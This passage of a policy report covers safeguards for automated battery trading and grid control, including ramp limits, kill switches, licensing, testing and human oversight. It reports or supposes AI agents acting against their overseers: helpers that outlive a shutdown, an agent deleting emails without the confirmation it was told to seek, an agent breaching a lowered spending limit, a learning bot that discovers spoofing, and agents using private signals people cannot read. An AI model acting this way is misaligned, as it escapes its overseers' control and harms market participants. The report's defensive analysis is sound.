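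If many batteries sell at once, the extra supply may bring the price down and keep the sum below the threshold. In that case, consumers benefit from the trigger being known. But the batteries will have less charge later in the evening, when the shortage could be worse.

Once the cap applies, batteries may also stop recharging. Suppose the uncapped price is above A$600 per megawatt-hour all day, so a battery both buys and sells at A$600. If it loses 10% of the energy it buys, it pays A$667 for every megawatt-hour it sells, a loss of A$67 before counting wear. An optimiser would leave the battery idle, even though the grid needs its energy in the evening. Pumped hydro had a similar problem in 2022, when AEMO issued 14 directions to pumps so that reservoirs would have water for the peaks. Compensation for those directions cost A$9.6 million.

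A firm might also trigger the cap on purpose. Suppose the sum is A$20,000 below the threshold at 17:00, when a retailer's own power stations cover all its customers' demand, so a high price costs it nothing. At 19:00 the retailer will be 1,000 MW short for an hour, at an expected price of A$1,500. If it can push the price to A$23,200 for a single interval at 17:00, the cap takes effect and saves it 1,000 × A$900 = A$900,000 two hours later. This works only if the market needs the retailer's plants to meet demand at 17:00, and the AEMC and AEMO documents describe no such case. An optimiser that schedules a whole portfolio could still find the strategy if its model included the threshold.

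China's stock market illustrates a risk of fixed triggers. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then dropped the rule, saying it had had a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a halt traps them. Australian generators acted because they faced a loss on fuel, not because they risked being unable to sell. Hiding the trigger or making it random would make it harder to exploit, but firms need to know when the cap will apply to price their contracts. A cap that stays above the cost of fuel would address the main problem of 2022 more directly.

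### Breakers aimed at algorithms

The breakers described so far apply to human traders and software alike, but others are designed for the speed and volume of automated trading. EU financial rules require futures exchanges, including those that trade power futures, to be able to cancel a firm's open orders (a kill switch), slow the flow of orders, and limit how many orders a firm sends for each trade it makes. These rules don't cover spot power exchanges. EU energy law instead requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "effective systems and risk controls", as Nord Pool notes, so much of the responsibility lies with the firm.

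A message limit stops a faulty program from flooding an exchange with orders. If the limit is 100 orders per trade, a firm that sends 5,000 orders and makes 20 trades has sent 250 per trade, or 2.5 times the limit. But the limit doesn't restrict the size of each order, and a single order was enough to disrupt the Finnish market. A strict limit could also prevent a battery operator from correcting its offers after receiving a better forecast.

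A kill switch can leave a firm with an open position. Suppose a program sells 50 MWh and is set to buy it back later, but the exchange cancels its orders first. The firm then has to deliver 50 MWh it doesn't have, or pay the imbalance price for it. The switch should therefore stop the program but let a person keep trading. Under central dispatch, deleting a plant's offers would remove its capacity from the market, so the operator would need a safe standing offer to use instead. Breeden of the Bank of England has raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch for AI agents, but it remains only a suggestion.

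Another approach makes speed less valuable. In continuous trading, the first program to react to a new forecast gets the best price. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that stock exchanges should collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and clear them together at one price. A program that reacts in one millisecond then usually has no advantage over one that reacts in ten.

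Power markets already use slower forms of batch clearing, in which orders are cleared together at set times. Australia clears all offers together every five minutes, and since June 2024 Europe has held three intraday auctions for each delivery day. Continuous trading still runs alongside the European auctions, and replacing it entirely has only been proposed. Batch clearing also does nothing to stop programs that use the same forecast from herding.

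Price caps, trading halts and market suspension would not have stopped the Dutch reserve swings. Batteries can respond to the imbalance price after trading has closed, without placing an order, so TenneT had to limit the equipment itself.

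## Limits built into batteries, appliances and large loads

A limit built into a battery's controls still holds when the bidding software misreads the price. Britain and Australia are writing such limits into their rules for household devices, and data centres have made the issue urgent in North America.

### Ramp limits

A ramp limit restricts how fast a plant or battery may change its output. Under the Dutch limit of 20% of capacity per minute, a 1,000 MW battery fleet needs ten minutes to go from charging at full power to discharging at full power, so reserves have to offset a change of 200 MW a minute.

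The limit also makes overshoots smaller. In the earlier example, the 150 MW on-off fleet turned a 100 MW shortage into an imbalance that swung between a 250 MW shortage and a 50 MW surplus. With the Dutch limit, that fleet can change its output by only 30 MW a minute. If it follows a price that is one minute old, the imbalance ends up alternating between a 10 MW shortage and a 20 MW surplus. With a two-minute-old price, it swings between a 40 MW shortage and a 50 MW surplus, less than a third of the original swing.

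The drawback is that help arrives more slowly too, so batteries that provide fast reserves need an exemption.

### Random delays for car chargers

Setting a ramp for every car charger would be impractical, but random start times make their combined load rise gradually. Without them, if 100,000 chargers of 7 kW were set to start when a cheap tariff began at 22:00, they would add 700 MW of demand at once.

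| How the chargers start | Time to reach 700 MW | Average ramp (MW per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 1 second | 42,000 |
| Evenly over ten minutes | 10 minutes | 70 |
| Evenly over half an hour | 30 minutes | 23 |

On the small grid described in the blackout section, a sudden 700 MW of demand would make the frequency fall by about 0.44 hertz per second. If the chargers' start times are spread over ten minutes, about 167 start each second, adding 1.2 MW. Each charger can do this without information about the others.

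In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* already require a charger, by default, to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. The charger picks a new delay each time, and must support a maximum of 1,800 seconds in case a later regulation requires it. The rules cover home and workplace chargers sold since 30 June 2022, but not public chargers or those of 50 kW and above. *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (Office for Product Safety & Standards, 2022) gives a tariff change and the return of power after an outage as two situations in which many chargers could start together.

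The same regulations also make the delay more necessary, because chargers normally come with default hours that avoid the weekday peaks of 08:00 to 11:00 and 16:00 to 22:00. If many drivers accept a default that begins at 22:00, their cars all become ready to charge at that moment.

Drivers can cancel the delay. If a tenth of them did so in the example, 70 MW of load would arrive at once and the other 630 MW would follow at 63 MW a minute, so the safeguard would still spread out most of the load.

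A more serious exception covers chargers that a third party controls to provide a service to the grid. The exception makes sense, because a ten-minute delay would make a charger useless for fast frequency response. But it also lets one firm's server start 100,000 chargers in the same second.

The UK government published a draft of *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* for consultation on 1 December 2025. The draft would replace the 2021 rules and extend the delay to home batteries and many kinds of electric heating from 31 December 2027. If cancelled, the delay would apply again at the next use. However, the draft exempts any service that a "load controller" directly controls, apparently even if no grid operator requested it. On that wording, a firm could switch on thousands of heat pumps at once when the wholesale price dropped.

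### Licences for firms that control many devices

The British government plans to deal with central control by licensing the firms that exercise it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) defines a load controller as anyone who creates a control signal for a household-scale device, or changes one to alter its effect. Control signals include "stop charging until midnight" and a 5 kW limit between 17:00 and 19:00, but not tariff data from which the device works out its own schedule. Firms that contract with households for these services would also need a licence.

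The government intended to lay the regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026. Applications would open in March 2027, and operating without a licence would become an offence in March 2028. Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), a decision published on 7 August, sets out how the energy regulator will run the scheme. If Ofgem hasn't decided on an application by the end of the transition period, the firm will get its licence automatically. This protects firms from Ofgem's delays, but it could also license a firm whose controls Ofgem hasn't finished checking.

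The "load control check" is the condition most relevant to overshoot. Before sending instructions, a firm would have to consider their effects on the devices and the wider grid, use trusted data and look for irregularities. Of the 25 organisations that commented, 14 agreed with the wording and six disagreed, mostly because they found "unintended or adverse consequences" too broad. The department replied that it expects firms to take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks, not to prevent every bad outcome.

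Licensed load controllers would also have to join Britain's Grid Code and Distribution Code, the technical rules for connecting to the networks. The bodies that run those codes have not yet decided which requirements will apply, so the licence currently contains no ramp limit in megawatts per minute.

The department also plans to exempt control that only benefits the consumer and doesn't serve grid operators or wholesale traders. A separate notice of proposed exemptions (2026) was open for comment until 7 September. A manufacturer whose cloud software schedules customers' heat pumps around their tariffs would be exempt. Those heat pumps might also avoid the random delay, because the manufacturer would be controlling them directly. Unless the final texts differ from the drafts, a million devices following one manufacturer's program could fall outside both safeguards.

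### Export limits and the solar backstop

Australia's main concern is too much power from rooftop solar on mild, sunny days when demand is low. Its emergency backstop lets local network companies reduce what rooftop systems export or pause their generation. According to the NSW Government's *The Emergency Backstop Mechanism*, networks in New South Wales may do this only when AEMO instructs them. Western Australia, South Australia, Queensland and Victoria already have a backstop. Victoria's began on 1 October 2024, according to Energy Matters' *What is Emergency Backstopping and How Will It Impact My Solar System?*

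In New South Wales, the network company Essential Energy says the backstop rollout will start on 23 November 2026, proceed by postcode and cover the whole state by early February 2027. It applies to new and upgraded systems of up to 200 kW. Installers must test the connection to the network company's server. Endeavour Energy's *Solar retailers register all new and upgrading systems up to 200 kW* explains that they must set a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW where a home has no reliable internet. Existing systems are exempt, so the backstop can reach more solar only as people install or upgrade panels.

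The same technology supports flexible export limits, which rise when the local network has room and fall when it doesn't. A fixed limit has to be low enough for the most crowded hour of the year. In a South Australian trial reported by RenewEconomy, most customers could export up to 10 kW for 98% of the time, compared with a fixed cap of 1.5 kW. Under that cap, a home with 6 kW to spare would lose 4.5 kW of exports even when the network had room.

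New South Wales customers can decline flexible exports, according to the Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water's *Industry webinar questions and answers* (2025). However, anyone who installs a new system must accept the backstop. This requirement is easier to defend if emergencies stay rare. A home exporting 5 kW loses only 10 kWh of sales during a two-hour pause, but frequent pauses would in effect make its owner help balance the grid without pay.

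### Frequency response and ride-through

A battery can also measure the grid's frequency and correct its output without waiting for a price or a message. A simple rule is

output = market schedule + k × (50 − f)

where f is the measured frequency in hertz and k sets the strength of the response. Suppose a 10 MW battery has a k of 50 MW per hertz and is charging at full power because electricity is cheap. If the frequency drops to 49.9 hertz, the rule adds 5 MW and the battery charges at only 5 MW, whatever the price is. A battery already selling 10 MW can't add anything, so its owner has to keep some capacity and some energy unsold.

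The gradual slope matters because a single cutoff would itself cause herding. If every battery in a fleet charging at 1,000 MW stopped at exactly 49.9 hertz, the balance would change by 1,000 MW at once. Frequency response also does little to control local voltage, and the Iberian blackout began with local voltage problems.

Ride-through settings keep equipment connected during short disturbances. A rule might require a device to stay connected if the voltage falls to 20% of normal for up to 0.15 seconds. The rule also has to cover repeated dips like those in Virginia. Data centres that switch to backup power also need a limit on how fast they return to the grid. At 100 MW a minute, 1,000 MW would take ten minutes to return. An immediate return would cause a larger shock than the 100,000 chargers.

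Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid company cut their demand remotely during an emergency that already requires power cuts. This would help in a shortage like the one in 2021, but it wouldn't have helped in Virginia, where the data centres disconnected on their own. NERC's alert of May 2026 addresses such losses of demand, but its requirements apply to grid companies, not data centres.

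### Confining a learned controller

Checking each action before the battery carries it out would answer Fluence's objection that learning agents can't reliably respect physical limits. The checker defines a safe set, which contains every action that respects the limits at that moment. If the agent's proposal is in the set, it goes ahead. If not, the checker replaces it with the nearest action that is, a step known as projection:

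choose v in S to minimise ‖v − u‖²

Here u is the proposed action, S is the safe set and v is the action the equipment carries out.

For a single battery, projection changes the requested output to the nearest value within the limits. If the agent asks an idle 10 MW battery for full output and the ramp limit is 2 MW a minute, the battery moves to 2 MW in the first minute. With two batteries behind a line that can carry 10 MW, the safe set is v₁ + v₂ ≤ 10. If the agent proposes 8 MW and 6 MW, which is 4 MW too much, projection cuts each by 2 MW, to 6 MW and 4 MW. The squared changes add up to 8, compared with 16 if the whole cut came from one battery.

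The safe set must also account for future needs. A battery that has promised 5 MW of reserves for half an hour needs 2.5 MWh stored. If it holds 4 MWh, it can safely sell only 1.5 MWh, even though selling more would break no limit right now. Without this rule, the agent could reach a point where the safe set is empty and the checker has no safe action to offer.

If the checker works and its measurements are right, the agent can't break a listed limit, however badly it has learned. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the agent, but it does require an accurate model of the grid. Suppose the limit is 10 MW because the voltage is allowed to rise by 2% and the model assumes that each megawatt raises it by 0.2%. If the true figure is 0.3%, the two batteries can raise the voltage by 3% while the checker reports that everything is safe. Designing for 0.3% from the start would cut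 the limit to 6.7 MW, but the owner would then lose a third of the batteries' usable output even if the true figure was 0.2%.

A similar error arises when programs with different owners share the line. If five programs each assume they can use its full 10 MW, together they could send 50 MW. Somebody has to divide the capacity among them, much as flexible export limits do for rooftop solar.

Projection also doesn't restrict commercial behaviour, since an agent can keep a battery idle to raise the price without breaking any physical limit. The checker is more promising for overshoot, because a ramp limit is easy to state and doesn't need a detailed grid model. Britain's load control check could accommodate such a filter, since the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero hasn't prescribed specific controls and is asking firms what they already do.

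### The central channel as a point of failure

A server that can switch off thousands of devices in an emergency can also do so by mistake or under an attacker's control. In New South Wales, the network companies must wait for AEMO's instruction, but that rule wouldn't stop an intruder who could send commands from their servers.

Britain plans extra cyber-security duties for firms that could control 300 MW or more. The UK government's *Large load controllers* says this threshold is based on the devices' rated capacity, whether or not they are running. About 43,000 car chargers at 7 kW each would reach it. The duties are part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* placed at report stage in the House of Lords in September 2026. The load control licence has its own cyber-security condition, and newly licensed firms would get 18 months from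 March 2028 to show that they meet it. By then, firms could be controlling much more demand, since the government wants 10 to 12 GW of flexible consumer demand by 2030.

Limits stored in the device would contain the effects of a false command, but the British rules weaken them in two ways. First, the maximum random delay has to be adjustable over the communications network, so the authorities can lengthen it, but someone who took over the channel could also shorten it. A minimum delay that no remote command can change would fix this for chargers that don't provide fast reserves. Second, the draft regulations require a device to ignore a signal that endangers people or property, but they don't cover signals that endanger the grid. They therefore wouldn't block a command to start charging that is safe for each house but reaches 100,000 others in the same second.

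Losing the communication channel can also cause trouble. Suppose 200,000 homes are each exporting 5 kW when a server fails, and their inverters are set to fall back to 1.5 kW if they lose contact. The grid would lose 700 MW at once, unless the inverters reduced their output gradually or waited different lengths of time before reducing it.

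## Testing before deployment and human intervention afterwards

A ramp limit contains the harm from a bad decision but doesn't improve the decision. Before letting new bidding software run a fleet of batteries, an owner needs evidence of how the software behaves in bad conditions and alongside similar software. Once the software is live, people can correct only the mistakes that develop slowly enough for them to notice.

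### What a backtest leaves out

A backtest runs the software on past prices and adds up what it would have earned. It can expose coding errors and poor forecasts, but, like training on old prices, it doesn't show how prices would react to the software's bids. This flaw is serious when many owners run copies of the same program, because their combined bids can move the price even if each battery is too small to do so alone.

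Take a 10 MW battery that buys at €20 per MWh at midday and sells at €140 in the evening, loses 10% of what it buys, and has wear costs of €15 per MWh sold. Suppose each such battery raises the midday price by €0.50 and lowers the evening price by €0.50. With n copies, the profit per megawatt-hour sold is

(140 − 0.5n) − (20 + 0.5n) ÷ 0.9 − 15

| Copies | Midday price (€) | Evening price (€) | Profit in the backtest (€/MWh) | Profit with all copies trading (€/MWh) |
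|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.50 | 139.50 | 102.78 | 101.72 |
| 50 | 45 | 115 | 102.78 | 50.00 |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 102.78 | −2.78 |

If a hundred owners each ran the backtest, they would all expect about €103, but they would all lose money. Good software would detect the shrinking gap and trade less, but a backtest can't show whether the software being tested does this. It also can't reveal an overshoot, because the recorded imbalance stays the same whatever the batteries do.

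### Running many agents in a closed loop

In a closed-loop simulation, the agents' actions change the prices that they see next. Each round has four steps:

1. The simulator publishes prices and the grid's imbalance, with the same delay as the real system operator.
2. Each agent reads them and submits a bid or changes its battery's output.
3. A grid model adds up the outputs, applies ramp and line limits, and calculates the new imbalance.
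4. A reserve model covers that imbalance and sets the next price.

The Belgian simulation of imbalance prices worked like this, but with simple on-off batteries in place of commercial software. A firm testing its own product doesn't have its competitors' software. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests, in which firms enter their agents into a shared environment and all see the results. Where that isn't possible, a firm can build plausible competitors, for example from copies of its own agent, although the results then depend on its guesses about them. A system operator could host joint tests for batteries, because it already has the grid model and owns no battery that it might favour.

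One run isn't enough, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a firm simulates 300 quarter-hours and sees no dangerous overshoot. If the true chance of an overshoot in each were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The firm can be fairly confident that the chance is under 1%. But a year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so a 1% chance in each would still mean about 350 overshoots. To support a claim of no more than one a year, the firm would need about 105,000 clean runs, and those would cover only the conditions it had thought to simulate.

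For that reason, testers should also break things on purpose. Reid and colleagues suggest feeding agents delayed, contradictory and malformed data to find out whether the whole system contains a fault or makes it worse. For a battery fleet, useful stress scenarios would include these:

| Scenario | What the fleet should do |
|---|---|
| The imbalance price stops updating during a shortage | Stop following the price and return gradually to schedule |
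| The price falls while customers are being cut off, as in Texas in 2021 | Hold its output and alert a trader |
| A forecast is a thousand times too high, as in Finland in 2023 | Refuse any offer above the batteries' capacity |
| Every owner receives the same wrong weather forecast | Keep some energy back and stay within its ramp limit |
| The owner's server fails | Follow the last approved schedule, then ramp down after a random delay |
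| Competitors with ten times the capacity run the same software | Reduce its response before the imbalance reverses |

### From shadow running to a full fleet

An owner can then give the software control in stages. The table shows a plan with illustrative thresholds for a hypothetical fleet of ten 10 MW batteries.

| Stage | What the software may do | Criteria for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Trade in a simulated market | No physical limit broken in any run; with 1,000 MW of similar batteries, peak reserve use rises by no more than 5% |
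| Shadow running, 8 weeks | Read live data and record the bids it would have sent | No recorded bid outside the limits |
| Advisory only, 8 weeks | Propose bids for a trader to approve | Traders catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors |
| One battery, 12 weeks | Trade 10 MW without approval | No order outside its permissions; every weekly stop drill ends safely |
| Full fleet | Trade 100 MW without approval | Any breach sends it back to one battery |

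Shadow running shows whether the software can handle late data and odd market notices. Like a backtest, it can't show how the software's bids would move prices, because the bids are never sent. Advisory operation adds a trader's judgement, and the rejected bids are a useful record of what the software gets wrong. But a trader can only judge one firm's bid, which may look sensible and still cause an overshoot if fifty other firms send the same one.

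The live trial with one battery can't test for herding either, since 10 MW is too small to disturb a national grid. Only the simulation tests for it, so an owner should repeat the simulation whenever the software changes or many competitors adopt the same software. *AI for the Grid*, from the American policy think tank CSIS, also calls for test environments, regulatory sandboxes and digital twins (software replicas of the physical grid) before wide deployment.

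### Scenarios of interacting agents

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes four interactions that may be worth simulating, set in a future grid where AI agents run homes, virtual power plants and parts of the control room. The researchers, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, built these scenarios by reasoning from earlier research and ran no simulations of their own.

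In the first scenario, trading bots read an optimistic forecast for renewable energy as a reason to buy. The price rises, other bots follow the trend, and trade media reports set off more buying until the price crashes. This mechanism comes from share trading and fits electricity badly. A forecast of more wind should make a bot sell power rather than buy it. A trader with no customers has to resell whatever it buys before delivery or settle it at the imbalance price, so a bubble in one quarter-hour's power can't outlast the trading session. A bubble in next year's futures is easier to imagine. Darius and colleagues cite a study of herding during oil price swings and crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic, but that isn't evidence about AI agents in power auctions.

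The second scenario is tacit collusion through a shared software supplier. The evidence for it is somewhat better, and includes a simulation in which learning agents that set prices for car charging colluded moderately. In the third scenario, some agents follow trends, others bet against them, and a few place small orders to lure the trend-followers. Prices then swing unpredictably, because each group keeps changing the conditions that the others respond to.

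In the fourth, which goes furthest, agents that cooperate on tasks such as frequency control learn to exchange their own signals, which are efficient but unreadable to people. An attacker or a small fault disrupts the signals, the cooperation breaks down, and failures spread until customers lose power. Agents have developed private signals in experiments. In one that the paper cites, selective communication between agents on a smart grid cut messages by 30–40% while keeping the voltage at least as stable. The real blackouts it cites, in Italy in 2003 and Ukraine in 2015, didn't involve AI agents inventing signals. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the agents are present and that people run today's control centres.

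The scenarios are worth using as test cases, though they provide almost no evidence of how likely the events they describe are. For instance, a simulation could mix trend-followers, contrarians and manipulators in different proportions and look for the mix that breaks the market.

### Controls for agents that no single firm governs

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort systems by who can make rules for all the agents in them. One firm may govern every agent, several firms may share a set of rules, or nobody may be in charge. They place battery bidding, such as that done by Tesla's Autobidder, in the second group. Each owner can control its own agent but can't see or change the others, so the market operator has to provide some of the safeguards.

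Two proposed safeguards against destabilising feedback are compulsory delays between a decision and the resulting trade, and monitoring of the whole population of agents, linked to graduated circuit breakers. For agents that draw on a shared resource, the proposal also includes keeping the trigger levels secret so that agents can't exploit them.

Both ideas would need changes to suit electricity. A delay gives people time to react, but in the models of implicit balancing, longer delays tended to make matters worse. Secret triggers would make contracts harder to price, as price caps do. Population monitoring has fewer drawbacks, and a system operator could start with the batteries it already meters.

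Most of the report's evidence comes from language models. In one experiment, when two independent models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In another, language-model agents sharing a simulated fishery or pasture usually exhausted it, even though a sustainable strategy was available. These results are a good reason not to assume that agents from different suppliers will make different mistakes. They are weaker evidence about price forecasts and optimisers, which work differently. Reid and colleagues say their framework may extend to other kinds of agent but don't claim that it does, and they offer the controls as options rather than requirements. None of their evidence for these controls comes from a trial in a power market.

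### How much time a person has

A person can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm occurs

On a power grid, the right-hand side ranges from milliseconds to months.

| Time available | Typical action | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 seconds | A relay disconnects a faulty line | Choose the settings in advance |
| Up to 30 seconds | Containment reserves respond to the frequency | Choose the size and slope of the response in advance |
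| Up to 5 minutes | Automatic reserves respond; an autobidder sends a rebid | Set limits, watch for alarms, stop the program |
| 5 to 15 minutes | An operator calls on manual reserves; a trader corrects a position | Approve individual actions, if there are few |
| Hours | A firm bids in the day-ahead auction or starts a coal plant | Review the reasons, then approve |
| Weeks or months | A firm changes a model or raises a limit | Decide after new tests |

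In the Iberian blackout, only 24 seconds passed between the first large disconnection near Granada and the loss of the lines to France. No approval step could have worked in that time. Human intervention can help, though not immediately, when a battery fleet reverses direction every minute or two. If a trader needs one minute to notice the problem, two to understand it and one to act, they will be too late to affect the first swing but can prevent the tenth.

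People may not intervene even when they have enough time, as the mistaken Finnish order for the next day's power showed. They should therefore approve decisions that are large, rare and hard to reverse, and set limits in advance for fast ones.

An approval system also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. If every unapproved bid expired, a trader who stepped away during a shortage could take 100 MW off the market. It would be safer to keep the last approved bid in force, within the battery's physical limits, and pass the request to someone else.

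### What a stop command must leave running

Stopping the bidding program is different from stopping the batteries. If a 100 MW fleet is discharging at full power and the stop command cuts its output to zero, the grid loses 100 MW at once. Under the Dutch ramp limit, the fleet would take five minutes to stop and would deliver about 4.2 MWh on the way down. A sensible stop command should therefore block new decisions by the agent while leaving these running:

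- Protection relays, cooling and the controls that keep the cells within safe limits.
- Ramp limits, so that the shutdown is gradual.
- Any frequency response that the owner has sold to the system operator.
- Meters and the data link to the operator.
- A trader's access to the market, so that someone can cover the fleet's open positions.

Exchange kill switches do only part of this job, because they cancel orders but don't control the battery. A stop command may also fail to reach some of the software. Reid and colleagues describe agents that start other agents as helpers, and warn that these can keep running after someone has shut down the original. They suggest passing the shutdown command on to every helper and giving each a time limit, so that it stops even if the command never arrives.

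### Why an instruction isn't a permission

In early 2026, an AI agent deleted the emails of a director of alignment at Meta while she watched. She wrote on X that she had told the agent to confirm before acting and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. Reid and colleagues cite the incident as an example of a public failure.

Her instruction was text that the model was supposed to follow. If the mail system had required her approval for each deletion, the emails would have survived whatever the model did with the instruction. One mishap with one person's mailbox doesn't show how often agents exceed their authority, but a trading agent restricted only by instructions would have the same weakness. An agent told to "never sell the last 20% of the charge" could still try to sell it, whereas a battery controller that rejects the sale would enforce the limit.

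For trading, the owner could put a separate program, a gateway, between the agent and the exchange. The gateway would hold the exchange password and reject any order outside the agent's permissions. It would have to check running totals as well as single orders, since an agent limited to 10 MWh per order could still sell 200 MWh in twenty orders. The agent must not be able to change the gateway's settings, because it could then remove its own limits.

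Permissions also have to be current. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that starts negotiating with a $20,000 limit. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through, but the agent closes a deal above the new limit because it checked the limit only at the start. A power trader might likewise cut an agent's limit from 50 MWh to 20 MWh when a storm approaches. The gateway should apply the new limit to the next order and cancel any open orders that exceed it.

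### Over-reliance and workload

Human approval adds little safety if people approve everything. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

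The result may not carry over to control-room staff, because they are trained and have a stake in the outcome. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine relied on online workers with no stake in their tasks. The bias was much weaker or absent in the studies that gave experts realistic tasks from their own field. This is encouraging, but neither publication reports a test on grid operators.

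There is little experience to study so far. In an International Energy Agency survey cited by CSIS, 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their assets, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred it to advise them. One advisory tool, GridOptions, offers transmission control room staff several plans for relieving an overloaded line. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI tools of its kind in a control room. Offering several plans gives operators a reason to compare them, although they may still habitually pick the first.

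There is better evidence that the workload can become excessive, though it comes from AEMO's manual dispatch in June 2022, which didn't involve AI. Approving an autobidder's bids could create a similar burden. Ten batteries that each rebid every five minutes produce 120 bids an hour. At 30 seconds per bid, one trader would spend the whole hour approving them, with no time to check the weather or the news. If software passed on only the riskiest 5%, the trader would have six bids an hour to review and could spend several minutes on each. That software would then need testing too, because nobody would review the other 95%.

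Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the firm has to slow the agents, pause some of them or add staff. They also recommend planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes making such exercises a standard test for organisations that use AI. In a live market, a planted error must not reach the exchange, so the gateway has to recognise and block it even if a reviewer approves it.

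People's skills also fade if the software does everything. Reid and colleagues propose reserving a share of decisions for people, which costs some profit if the software is better. A battery owner could limit that cost by having traders run one battery by hand for a few hours a week. The owner might also learn from this how much the software is worth.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's explanatory recitals narrow this for infrastructure to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure.

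Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Firms that use the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, and oversight should be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy. For a fast battery controller, well-chosen limits and a tested stop command could therefore meet the oversight requirement.

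These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A trading agent that only submits bids is probably not covered, because its purpose is to make money and the grid has separate equipment for protection. The best argument for covering it relies on the second half of the definition, since a faulty agent with control of enough batteries could endanger people's electricity supply. But the recital's emphasis on direct protection counts against this argument, and a battery owner can add that relays and reserves are there to keep a bad bid from causing a blackout.

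The answer could change with what the software does. A learned controller that keeps a line from overloading is much more likely to count as a safety component. If one program both trades and protects the line, the supplier might have to treat all of it as high-risk, which is a good reason to keep the two functions separate. A program that follows only rules written by people isn't an AI system under the Act's definition, so the Act doesn't cover it.

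An agent could contribute to a cascade through ordinary trading and still fall outside the human-oversight duty, because it was not intended to perform a safety function. Energy-market law applies separately and covers matters such as audits of trading strategies.

### AI in North American control rooms

North America has no equivalent law for AI in grid control. NERC's mandatory standards require certified operators in control rooms, whatever software they use. NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but it is guidance that utilities don't have to follow. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, the paper notes both the large number of new products and the growing complexity of the power system.

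ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, also plans to use AI mainly for advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision-support systems that would give human operators real-time insights and recommendations, so that they can decide faster and with better information. The operators would still make the decisions, but recommendations are hardest to check during an emergency.

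T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that EPRI and more than 25 partners, including NERC, PJM and Microsoft, are developing a shared method for judging whether an AI system is ready for grid operations. It will define levels of autonomy, ways systems can fail, and guardrails for different uses, and will provide templates for recording the evidence. The members include both suppliers of AI and the utilities that would buy it, and the method's value will depend partly on whether a product can fail the assessment.

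Existing rules can also miss a change in an AI tool. NERC's cyber-security standard CIP-010 requires utilities to keep a record, or baseline, of the software on important control systems and to manage any changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier can update a model and change how a tool behaves without altering that baseline. The firm advises utilities on compliance, so it benefits from such worries, but a simple example shows how the problem could arise. If a tool runs on the supplier's servers, a new model could start to recommend larger changes in battery output while the software on the utility's own computers stays the same. The utility's earlier test results would then describe a model that is no longer in use. A contract could require the supplier to announce each update and keep the old model available until the utility has repeated its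 tests.

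## Legal duties of firms that trade by algorithm

Testing and supervision make harmful bids less likely, but the law determines who is responsible for those that still reach the market. The European Union, the United States and Australia all prohibit firms from trading deceptively in electricity markets, whether a person or a program places the order. They differ in what a firm must declare in advance and what a regulator must prove to establish a breach.

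### One trade that distorts a price

Suppose a firm owns a 100 MW battery and trades with software from an outside supplier. Power for the quarter-hour from 18:00 is selling at €100 per MWh. The software places orders to buy 100 MWh just below that price. Other firms' programs treat the orders as a sign of strong demand and raise their own bids to €108. The software sells them the battery's 25 MWh and cancels its buy orders. The firm has earned an extra 25 × €8 = €200 by faking demand, which is known as spoofing.

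Suppose also that no one told the software to do this. It tried different orders, and placing large buy orders just before a sale brought more profit. There is no public evidence that a learning agent has done this in a live electricity market. The assumption makes the legal question harder because no person planned to deceive anyone.

### Europe: declaring the algorithm

REMIT, the EU's regulation on wholesale energy trading, has banned market manipulation since 2011. A revision that took effect on 7 May 2024 added Article 5a, which covers firms that trade by algorithm. ACER explains Article 5a in the first of a series of articles on algorithms in its 2026 quarterly reports.

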